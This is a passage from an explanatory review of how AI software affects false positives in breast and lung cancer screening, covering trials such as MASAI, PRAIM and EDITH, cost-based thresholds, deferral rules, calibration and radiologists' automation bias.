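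An earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. Salim and colleagues cite 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans in DENSE, compared with 64 in their own Swedish trial. Of the women recalled after MRI, 17% had cancer in DENSE and 38% in the Swedish trial. The Swedish share was higher mainly because the AI had chosen a group with more cancer. It doesn't show that MRI was more specific in Sweden, because the DENSE figures imply about 78 false alarms per 1,000 scans, while the Swedish figure could range from 63, if none of the unresolved findings proved harmless, to 106, if all of them did.

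All these false alarms were additional, because radiologists had already cleared the women's mammograms. If all 4,555 high-risk women had MRI and the results held at the same rates, doctors would find about 290 cancers and perform biopsies on about 285 women with harmless findings. The programme would use the extra information from MRI to catch missed cancers. A trial of using MRI to reduce false alarms would instead scan women with suspicious mammograms and measure how many could safely avoid a biopsy.

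It is also unclear how many of the 36 cancers mammography could not have detected. For 16 of them, the program's score for hidden tumours or for future risk was higher than its score for signs of cancer, which fits the idea that the mammogram contained little direct evidence of the tumour. But Salim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mammograms had subtle suspicious signs in hindsight, and they plan to have radiologists read them again. If the second reading finds many of these cancers, part of the benefit could have been achieved without MRI, by looking more closely at the mammograms of women the AI had picked out.

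ScreenTrustMRI doesn't yet show whether earlier detection saves lives. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a study in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancer. One possible reason is that some of the extra cancers would never have advanced. In ScreenTrustMRI, five of the 35 surgically removed cancers were purely DCIS, so most were invasive.

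### Clinical data and blood tests

A patient's age and medical history can also help, but few studies measure how much they add to the full image. Ye and colleagues cite a lung screening model that combined image measurements with risk factors and reached an AUC of 0.93. Without a score for the images alone, that result doesn't show whether the risk factors contributed anything. The closest measurement comes from van Riel and colleagues, who found that age, sex, family history and the PanCan formula's other inputs added little to nodule size.

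The gain may be small partly because screening programmes already use some of this information to choose whom to invite. Everyone in the NLST had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 30 years, so smoking history varied less than in the general population and was less useful for distinguishing participants by risk. It might help more with incidental nodules, which are found in both heavy smokers and people who have never smoked.

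Wang, Cai and colleagues note that blood tests for tumour material have low sensitivity because blood contains little of that material. A positive result could still be a strong sign of cancer, but a negative one would seldom justify leaving a suspicious nodule alone, so the tests would do little to reduce false positives.

### What the extra information costs

An earlier CT scan already in a hospital's archive adds no radiation or delay, and the hospital only has to find it. A new follow-up scan adds a small dose of X-rays and months of waiting. During a 90-day wait, a cancer that doubles in volume every 100 days would grow from 8 mm to nearly 10 mm in diameter. PET exposes the patient to radiation from the tracer, and usually also from the accompanying CT scan.

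MRI uses no X-rays, but a breast scan requires an injected contrast agent, which occasionally causes an allergic reaction. Some people can't have the scan or don't want it. Of the 663 women in ScreenTrustMRI's MRI group, 14 had a medical reason not to have the scan and 90 did not attend.

The cost of finding a cancer with MRI depends heavily on who gets the scan. Strand (2026), in *Forskningsrapport*, reports one cancer per 15 MRI scans when AI selects the women, compared with one per 60 when doctors select them by breast density. If an MRI costs ten times as much as a mammogram, as Salim and colleagues assume, finding one cancer costs as much as 150 mammograms with AI selection and 600 with density selection. Ordinary Swedish screening needs about 200 mammograms to find one.

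These figures leave out the cost of biopsies and follow-up scans. They also come from the first round of MRI, which finds tumours that mammography may have missed for years. Later rounds would find fewer cancers, so the cost per cancer found would rise, and a larger share of the women flagged would not have cancer.

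## False positives in randomised trials and working screening programmes

Most of the tests described so far ran software on stored images. In a working screening programme, radiologists also read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman. The programme counts a false positive only if they recall a woman without cancer, so a harmless finding that the software flags but a radiologist dismisses doesn't count.

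### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening supported by a program called Transpara.

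Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists displayed the marks only after reading the images without them. For roughly the highest-risk 1% of examinations, radiologists were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

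| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, the final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI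 and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that AI support doesn't raise the interval cancer rate by more than a fifth.

The 95% confidence interval for the change in false positives runs from 9% fewer with AI to 11% more, so the trial rules out a large change in either direction but not a small one.

### More cancers for the same number of false alarms

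In the MASAI trial, the AI group had 83 more recalls than the ordinary screening group but only seven more false positives, so a lower threshold alone does not explain the extra cancers it found. Ordinary screening produced 2.9 false positives for every cancer found, and AI-supported screening produced 2.3. AI support therefore made screening better at distinguishing women with cancer from women without it. Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, but sensitivity for invasive cancers alone rose by a similar amount, from 71% to 78%.

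In the trial, this gain went towards finding more cancers, but a programme could use it to reduce false alarms instead. Assuming that scores follow two bell curves, as in the earlier conversions, lowering the AI group's sensitivity to the 73.8% of ordinary screening would have cut its false-positive rate to about 0.8%, or about 430 false alarms instead of 772. This estimate is rough because radiologists working with a program decided whom to recall, rather than a single score. Even at that stricter threshold, more than half of the recalled women would not have had cancer.

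Holding false positives steady is still an improvement on earlier computer-aided detection. Lång and colleagues note that the older systems raised false positives and costs so much that their use in screening could not be justified.

### Results from Germany, Denmark and Spain

Observational studies show AI in more routine use, but the women they compare may differ in ways unrelated to AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened in Denmark's Capital Region before AI was introduced with 58,246 screened afterwards. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human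 reading* reports on a Spanish programme that used both two-dimensional mammograms and tomosynthesis.

The table gives each figure without AI and then with AI. For Germany and Spain, the false-positive rate is the recall rate minus the cancer detection rate.

| Programme | Recall rate | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | 1.94% → 2.09% | 1.45% → 1.46% | 25.5% → 30.5% |
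| Germany (PRAIM, adjusted) | 3.83% → 3.74% | 3.26% → 3.07% | 14.9% → 17.9% |
| Denmark | 3.09% → 2.46% | 2.39% → 1.63% | 22.6% → 33.6% |
| Spain | 5.4% → 6.1% | 4.8% → 5.2% | 10.6% → 14.6% |

The predictive value rose in all four programmes, but false alarms fell clearly only in Denmark. In Spain they became more common, but the predictive value still rose because the programme found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.8.

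The German figures depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the AI group had a higher recall rate than the other group (44.5 per 1,000 women against 38.4) and a lower predictive value (14.5% against 15.6%). Radiologists in PRAIM could choose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and they could see beforehand which examinations it had tagged as normal. Some read the "normal" ones with the AI software and switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues therefore gave most weight to examinations that were comparable in which radiologists had read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal.

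The adjustment is reasonable, and the results were similar when the team used other methods. The AI group had a larger share of "normal" examinations, which should have lowered its recall rate, so its higher unadjusted rate probably came from radiologists who recalled more women with or without AI. But the adjustment reversed the result, and a correction that large is more prone to error than random assignment. Even after adjustment, the difference in recall could be due to chance.

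In Denmark's Capital Region, the false-positive rate fell by almost a third after AI was introduced, from 2.39% to 1.63%, but the typical gap between screens also grew from 845 to 993 days. Cancers had about five more months to grow, which would make them easier to find and raise the predictive value. The false-positive rate may also have been unusually high in the year before AI. *Outcome of breast cancer screening in Denmark* reports national rates of 1.88% to 2.08% between 2008 and 2015, and the 1.63% rate with AI is only 13% lower than the lowest of those.

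False positives may also have fallen in Denmark because one radiologist, instead of two, read two-thirds of the examinations after the change, leaving one fewer person to raise a false alarm. This can't be the whole explanation, since MASAI moved more than 90% of its AI group to single reading and had no drop in false positives. MASAI's instruction to recall most of the highest-scoring women may have cancelled out the effect there.

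False-positive rates differ between countries by more than any of these changes. Figures in *Comparisons of assessment pathways after abnormal mammography screening*, which describes screening without AI, imply rates of about 1.6% in Denmark, 2.9% in Norway and 5.0% in Spain. Danish screening also had the lowest sensitivity, at 70% compared with about 76% in the other two countries. Much of the variation in false positives therefore probably reflects how readily radiologists recall women, which a programme can change without any software.

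### How the software's false alarms differ from radiologists'

Current software used alone raises about as many false alarms as one radiologist. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI system with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish examinations. The two had similar accuracy but detected different cancers when the system's threshold was set to match the radiologists' average specificity. The system found 1,156 of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with the radiologists' 1,252, but it flagged 117 of the interval cancers, compared with their 39.

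They also raise different false alarms, as the interim figures from MASAI show:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 36,815 | 36 | 404 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 208 |

Screening found no cancer in 2,667 of the 2,875 women who had the highest score of 10. Radiologists recalled 208 of those 2,667 women and cleared the other 2,459. If the programme had recalled everyone who scored 10, its false-positive rate would have been about 6.7% instead of 1.5%. The whole AI group of 53,043 women had only 82 interval cancers, so the radiologists were nearly always right to clear the women they did not recall.

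The program had given a lower score to the other 404 women with false positives, about two-thirds of the total. Up to 114 of them may have been recalled for symptoms such as a lump, which the program had no information about. Radiologists therefore recalled at least 290 women because of their mammograms, although the program had not put them in the high-risk group.

PRAIM gives a better estimate of how many of the radiologists' false alarms the software could have prevented. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Following the tag every time would have avoided 1,885 of the group's 9,924 false positives, or 19%, but missed 20 of its 1,679 cancers. These false alarms are reducible, since existing software already tagged the examinations correctly.

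Reducing false positives further may mean missing more cancers. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* describes a program that rescored findings after radiologists had decided to recall the women, so all the benign findings had already looked suspicious to experts. It could have prevented 30% of the false-positive recalls, but it would have missed about 17 of the 295 cancers detected, lowering sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%. The mammograms dated from 2011 to 2013 and the program was a different one, so newer software might do better. The earlier tests on look-alike lung nodules gave a similar result.

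PRAIM's software could also add false alarms. When a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. After further discussion, doctors recalled 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer and 337 did not. The predictive value of these recalls was 38%, about twice that of the programme as a whole.

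### What the false alarms consist of

MASAI and PRAIM counted false alarms without sorting them by cause, but individual cases suggest some of the causes. RSNA's *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives* (2024) shows the mammogram of a 67-year-old Danish woman with calcium in the walls of her breast arteries. The program scored the area 85 out of 100 for suspicion. Two radiologists recognised the arteries and did not recall her. More labelled examples should fix this kind of error, because the radiologists could see on the mammogram that the calcium was harmless.

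The Danish program also did not receive women's earlier mammograms, which radiologists usually had, but earlier images do not always help. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations in which a program's AUC was 0.93 and did not change significantly when the program also received earlier examinations. Earlier scans did help with lung nodules. The Norwegian result covers all screened women, most of whom have nothing suspicious to compare, so it could hide a benefit for the difficult cases.

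Chest X-rays provide a more systematic list of causes. Hwang, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical outcomes and actual consequence of lung nodules incidentally detected*, studied a South Korean hospital that ran commercial software on its routine X-rays. Among 14,563 patients at clinics that didn't specialise in lung disease, the software reported unexpected nodules in 152. The researchers could establish what it had marked in 73 of them. In 22 of the 73 there was no nodule at all:

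| What the software had marked | Cases |
|---|---|
| Bone, including overlapping bone shadows | 7 |
| Lung vessels or lymph nodes | 6 |
| Collected fluid (effusion) | 3 |
| The aorta, the body's main artery | 2 |
| A collapsed area of lung | 1 |
| Fluid in the lung tissue (oedema) | 1 |
| Nothing that explained the mark | 2 |

More training examples could probably remove many of these errors. The aorta, for example, is present in every patient and has a fairly predictable position. More training X-rays may not fix errors involving bones and other vessels, because structures overlap in a chest X-ray as they do in a mammogram. A vessel that runs straight towards the detector looks like a round spot, and a dense patch inside a rib can look like a nodule behind it. In one 71-year-old woman, a CT scan showed that the supposed nodule was a harmless patch of dense bone in her fourth rib.

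The other 51 patients had a real abnormality, but only eight had cancer. Thirty-six had scars or granulomas left by old inflammation, five had active infection or inflammation, and two had other conditions. Hwang and colleagues count all 51 as true positives because the software's task was to find nodules. If the task were to find cancer, 65 of the 73 patients would be false positives, and the largest group of them would be those with real but harmless nodules.

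Some of the false alarms on harmless nodules also seem avoidable. The software's median score was 85% for the cancers and 22% for the old inflammation, but it reported anything above 15%. With a threshold of 35%, it would have left out at least three-quarters of the scars and granulomas and still reported about six of the eight cancers. Patients with old inflammation also tended to have scarring elsewhere in the lungs, which a program could learn to take into account. However, eight cancers are too few to set a threshold, and missing two of them would be serious.

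Another weakness of the sample is that the researchers excluded 79 of the 152 patients, mostly for lack of follow-up images. Doctors may have been more likely to order follow-up when a mark looked worrying, in which case false nodules were more common among the excluded patients.

Hwang and colleagues did not sort radiologists' false alarms in the same way. They cite a lung screening study in which AI produced more false positives than radiologists, and another in which using AI did not increase unnecessary recommendations for chest CT. The two results are compatible if doctors overrule most of the extra flags, as they did in MASAI.

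### England's EDITH trial

England launched a much larger breast screening trial on 23 November 2026. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It is recruiting women aged 50 to 71, whom the screening programme invites every three years, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). Women who attend screening at the 30 sites will take part unless they opt out, so the participants should closely resemble the women the programme normally screens.

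Two specialists now read every screening mammogram in England. The EDITH trial will test whether AI can replace one of them. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that at least one radiologist will still read each mammogram. The researchers will assess whether the software picks out suspicious areas that readers easily miss, and whether it makes reading more efficient without lowering current standards. The health service will change its practice only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the current method.

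The trial's size should also make it useful for measuring false positives. If half of the women have AI-supported reading and about 3% of women have a false alarm, the trial could measure a difference between the two groups to within about 3% of the false-alarm rate, compared with about 10% in MASAI. It would probably detect a 5% reduction in that rate, which MASAI could not have distinguished from chance.

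### What the trials can't say about training data

Each of these studies tested a finished product in a particular workflow, and none compared versions of the same program trained on different numbers of cases. Lång and colleagues report that Transpara's developers used more than 200,000 examinations for training and testing, including over 10,000 cancers. The German program's developers used more than 2 million images, or about 500,000 examinations at four images each. German screening had about twice the false-positive rate of Swedish screening both with and without AI, so the comparison cannot show whether the extra training data helped.

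Changes within a study are no easier to interpret. During PRAIM, the company updated its AI models three times, and Eisemann and colleagues report the results for all versions together. The Danish programme changed the score below which only one radiologist had to read the images. EDITH will compare AI-supported reading with two human readers. A drop in false positives there could come from the software, the change in the number of readers, or how radiologists respond to the software's advice.

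The MASAI researchers plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that they can run updated programs on them and compare the results with what happened to each woman. If a developer supplied versions that differed only in the number of training cases, the comparison would measure how many false alarms the extra cases removed in a real screening population. It would not show how radiologists would have responded to the new scores, and some apparent false alarms might be undiagnosed cancers.

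## Studies of what to do with cases the image cannot settle

If a finding is still ambiguous after the software has scored it, a screening programme can flag it for immediate tests, clear it, refer it for a human reading or a different kind of scan, or repeat the same scan later. The right choice depends on the probability of cancer and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Setting the threshold from costs

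If the only options are to flag or to clear, the threshold follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability of cancer, and let a missed cancer be R times as bad as a false alarm. Clearing the finding then has an expected cost of p × R, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging is better when p × R is larger than 1 − p, which gives:

flag if p > 1 / (1 + R)

If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a cancer risk of 1/51, or about 2%. Among 51 people with that risk, one has cancer on average and 50 don't, so flagging all of them does as much harm as flagging none.

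The formula also gives the R that a given threshold implies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds as low as 5% for sending breast cell samples to an expert, and a 5% threshold implies a ratio of about 19.

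More training data can improve the estimate of p, but it cannot determine R, which is a value judgement. If a programme flags findings with a 3% risk of being dangerous, 97% of them will be harmless, even if its software estimates that risk perfectly.

### Chow's rule for deferral

A third option is to defer the case to someone else or to another test. The standard rule comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states it for two classes and equally bad errors. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a deferral, with c below 0.5, the program should defer whenever the risk p lies between c and 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it would defer every case with a risk between 20% and 80%.

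Screening needs a more general version, because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm. According to *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, the best policy is to defer when the expected cost of deciding now exceeds the cost of deferring. In this example, a false alarm costs 1, a missed cancer costs 50 and a further look costs 0.5:

| Risk of cancer | Cost of clearing | Cost of flagging | Cost of deferring | Best choice |
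|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.5 | Clear |
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 60% | 30 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Flag |

With these penalties, the programme should clear findings with a risk below 1%, flag those above 50% and defer the rest. Without the option to defer, it would flag the finding with a 5% risk, and 19 out of 20 such flags would be false alarms.

In breast screening, deferring a case to a second radiologist can prevent a false positive, but recalling a healthy woman for an ultrasound already counts as a false positive.

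The share of cases deferred also depends heavily on the penalty assumed for deferring a case. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026) tested AI models that answer questions about images, including whether a CT slice shows a nodule. With a penalty of 0.5, the rule deferred no cases. At 0.3 it deferred 5%, and below 0.2 it deferred 26% to 27%.

### Two reasons for an uncertain score

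Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from an ambiguous image and epistemic when it comes from too few similar training cases. For example, a model might give each of two nodules a 50% chance of being malignant. If the training set held 2,000 nodules like the first, half of them malignant, the true risk is almost certainly between 48% and 52%. If it held only two like the second, one of them malignant, the true risk could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. More cases could show whether the second nodule is likely to be malignant, but would leave the first at 50%.

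The score doesn't distinguish between these situations, because it is a single number that doesn't record how many similar cases the network was trained on. A network can also give an unfamiliar cancer a score of 3% because the cancer resembles benign nodules in some irrelevant way. A deferral rule based on the score would then clear the cancer without human review.

Developers can look for uncertainty that more data might reduce by training several networks and comparing their scores. If all of them give 50%, the image is probably ambiguous, but if they range from 10% to 90%, more training cases might help. Models can also agree because they share a weakness. In *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, all four models missed the nodule in 50.5% of real cases, compared with the 38.4% expected if their errors were independent. Visual prompts (marks added to the image)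 cut these shared misses to between 3% and 5%, so most of the nodules were probably visible on the slices, although a mark can also reveal that there is something to find.

Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026), in *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, tested whether a difference between their program's scores for two images of the same patient helped to predict mistakes. The program misclassified 94 of 811 patients with a biopsy diagnosis. When it deferred the tenth of patients whose average scores were closest to 50%, 67 of those mistakes remained, compared with about 85 if it had deferred patients at random. Using the difference between the scores as well to choose which patients to defer still left 67 mistakes. This is partly because a confident average rules out a large difference. For example, two scores that average 95% can differ by at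 most 10 points.

### When a stated risk of 25% means 5%

These rules work only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that stated risks match actual ones. In a test by Dinnessen and colleagues, incidental lung nodules with an average stated risk of 25% had an actual risk of about 5%.

A difference in prevalence could explain most of this gap. About 7.8% of the nodules used to train the network were malignant, compared with 1.1% of the hospital nodules. If the network's scores reflected its training mix and nothing else differed, a score of 25% would correspond to a risk of about 4% in the hospital. Dinnessen and colleagues also suspect that a nodule's appearance predicts cancer less reliably in hospital patients, who have a wider range of other lung diseases.

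The network overstated the odds of cancer about sixfold. If it did so at every score, a hospital that applied the 2% threshold directly would flag nodules with a real risk as low as 0.3%. This would treat a missed cancer as more than 300 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than the intended 50 times. To flag only nodules with a real risk above 2%, the hospital would have to raise its cutoff to a score of about 11%.

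Correcting the scores this way would remove many false alarms without retraining the network. The order of the scores would not change, so the AUC would stay the same, which means a high AUC is no evidence of good calibration. The size of the correction is uncertain because the test had only 49 cancers. The researchers also repeated their 359 benign nodules until they had 4,406, to imitate the hospital's prevalence, and this exaggerates any bias in how they chose the original nodules.

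Poor calibration also undermines deferral. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating the exact risk. The decision depends only on whether the risk is above c and whether it is above 1 − c, so they train one classifier for each question. This is easier, but a classifier trained on one group of patients can still misplace the cut-offs for another.

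### Scanning after one year or two

*Recalibration of a Deep Learning Model for Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Images* (Landy, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used recalibrated scores to decide how long people could wait for their next lung scan. The researchers took an existing network's score for whether a nodule was malignant now and converted it into the chance that the next yearly screen would lead to a cancer diagnosis. They studied 10,831 NLST scans that showed a solid nodule of at least 5 mm but had not led to a cancer diagnosis before the next screen. The next screens led to 195 cancer diagnoses.

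Everyone in the trial had yearly scans, so the researchers could count the diagnoses that a two-year gap would have delayed:

| Scans followed by a two-year gap | Cancers delayed by a year | Extra people spared a scan per extra cancer delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 66% (7,148) | 20 | 357 |
| 80% (8,665) | 38 | 84 |
| 90% (9,748) | 72 | 32 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it, and the first row with scanning everyone yearly. Each step down the table spares fewer people a scan per delayed cancer diagnosis than the step before. A programme that counts a one-year delay as equal to 50 unnecessary scans should therefore accept the 80% setting but reject the 90% one.

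The network was much better than the existing nodule categories at identifying who could wait two years between scans. Both approaches would have allowed a two-year gap after about 66% of scans, but the network would have delayed the diagnosis of 20 cancers, compared with 69 if everyone in Lung-RADS category 2, which covers the nodules least likely to be cancer, had waited two years. Adding age, smoking history and other risk factors to the network's score did not improve its AUC of 0.87.

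The delays could still do serious harm. At roughly the 66% setting, 14 of the 19 delayed cancers with a known stage were at stage 1 or 2, when a year's wait may substantially reduce the chance of a cure. The network was also trained partly on NLST scans. The researchers scored each scan with versions that had not been trained on it, but they had no second screening population to test the method on.

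### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist

Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (September 2026), in *TRUST*, describe a method for dismissing low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them. During training, the software repeatedly recalculates the score below which it would dismiss an image, and penalises the network for every cancer that scores below or just above that threshold. The researchers then set the final threshold on 20% of the cases, aiming to send at least 98% of cancers to radiologists, and tested it on the other 80%. They report upper limits, with 99% confidence, on the cancer rate among dismissed women. The numbers of missed cancers below are calculated from those limits.

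| Collection | Cases tested | Dismissed | Cancers among them | Upper limit on cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian screening | 4,797 | 947 (19.7%) | 1 | 0.70% |
| American and Australian screening | 9,530 | 1,364 (14.3%) | 6 | 1.06% |

Radiologists would still read more than 80% of the mammograms. But the method dismissed more than a version trained on the same cases with the dismissal threshold fixed during training, which dismissed only 9.9% of the American and Australian collection. The network's AUC was only 0.71 to 0.72, so a more accurate network could probably dismiss many more.

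The upper limits are less reassuring than they seem. Cancers made up 2.5% and 4.1% of the test collections, far more than in ordinary screening. In a programme where 0.6% of women have cancer, a group chosen at random would meet a limit of 0.70%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, a programme would need to dismiss about 4,600 women and find no cancer among them. The Canadian threshold was also fragile because it depended on the lowest-scoring of only 30 cancers in the cases used to set it.

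Dismissing low-risk mammograms saves reading time but doesn't necessarily reduce false positives. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls also rose by nearly 15%. Since the positive predictive value stayed the same, false positives must have risen by about as much.

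### Programs that report their own uncertainty

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a program that clears or recalls a woman when its uncertainty is low, and otherwise leaves the mammogram to two radiologists. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested it on 41,469 past examinations, using half to set the thresholds and half to evaluate them. They measured uncertainty separately from the cancer score because, Verboom explains, neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the score alone is not always a good guide.

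The program classed its results as certain for 38% of examinations and deferred the other 62%. Its AUC was 0.96 in the certain group and 0.87 in the deferred group. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, its false-positive rate at 95% sensitivity would be about 20% in the certain group and 52% in the deferred group, so it did separate easy cases from hard ones. In the certain group, it missed one cancer that radiologists had found, a case of DCIS.

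The strategy cut the radiologists' reading by 38% but hardly changed the number of false alarms (recalls minus detected cancers), which was about 17 per 1,000 examinations with either the strategy or ordinary double reading. The software would also have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, although most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

A newer system indicates whether radiologists should trust a positive AI result, trust a negative one or rely on their own judgement, but leaves every decision to them. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on this research, which was presented at the RSNA conference in December 2026. Average sensitivity was 95% with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The share of cleared cases that were truly free of cancer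 was 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4%, respectively.

Specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence the guidance reduced false alarms. The low figures for cleared cases imply that around half of the test cases were cancers, whereas nearly all the women cleared in ordinary screening are healthy. Hall doesn't give the share of cases in the uncertain group or the errors among the others, so it is hard to compare the system with the Dutch one. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says the system needs larger reader studies and tests in more varied screening populations.

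### Who gets the difficult cases

Deferral usually lowers the error rate among the cases the software keeps, but serious mistakes can remain. With a threshold fixed in advance, the program that Nazarov and colleagues tested deferred 76 of 811 patients. Of those 76, 44 had cancer (58%, compared with 33% of all patients). The program kept the other 221 patients with cancer and classified 46 of them as benign. Flagging patients at a risk well below 50% would have caught some of these 46 but also caused more false alarms.

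Deferred cases still need an answer, and the person who receives them may have no better information than the programme had. In the cost example, immediately flagging a finding with a 5% risk had an expected cost of 0.95. A reader who saw nothing more in the image would also have to flag it, so the cost would be 0.95 plus the reader's time. A further test with a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 80% and a cost of 0.1 would reduce the total to about 0.42. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the new information rather than from deferring the case.

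Radiologists sometimes see more than the software. RSNA shows the mammograms of two women, aged 63 and 67, with invasive cancers that the Dutch program would have cleared if it had worked alone. The program was uncertain about both, and the radiologists who read the mammograms had recalled both women. A better program might have avoided these errors. But the program was also more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, and dense tissue hides tumours from radiologists too. An ultrasound or MRI scan would probably help many of these women more than another look at the same mammogram.

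The software can also make the human reader less accurate. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. Radiologists who worked without AI had 32% higher sensitivity on those 14 than radiologists who used it. If the software defers a case but still shows a low score, the radiologist may follow the score instead of giving the independent opinion that deferral was meant to provide.

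Waiting adds information only if the finding is likely to change measurably before the next scan, and a slow-growing cancer may not. Waiting also helps some people and harms others. If 1,000 people have nodules with a 5% risk of cancer, waiting could spare up to 950 of them an unnecessary biopsy, though they would face another scan and months of worry. The other 50 have cancer, and the delay could most harm those whose tumours are growing fast but are still curable. Delays can also affect people with small nodules. When Landy and colleagues set their threshold so that only ten cancer diagnoses were delayed, six of the ten people had had nodules of just 4 to 5 mm at the previous screen.
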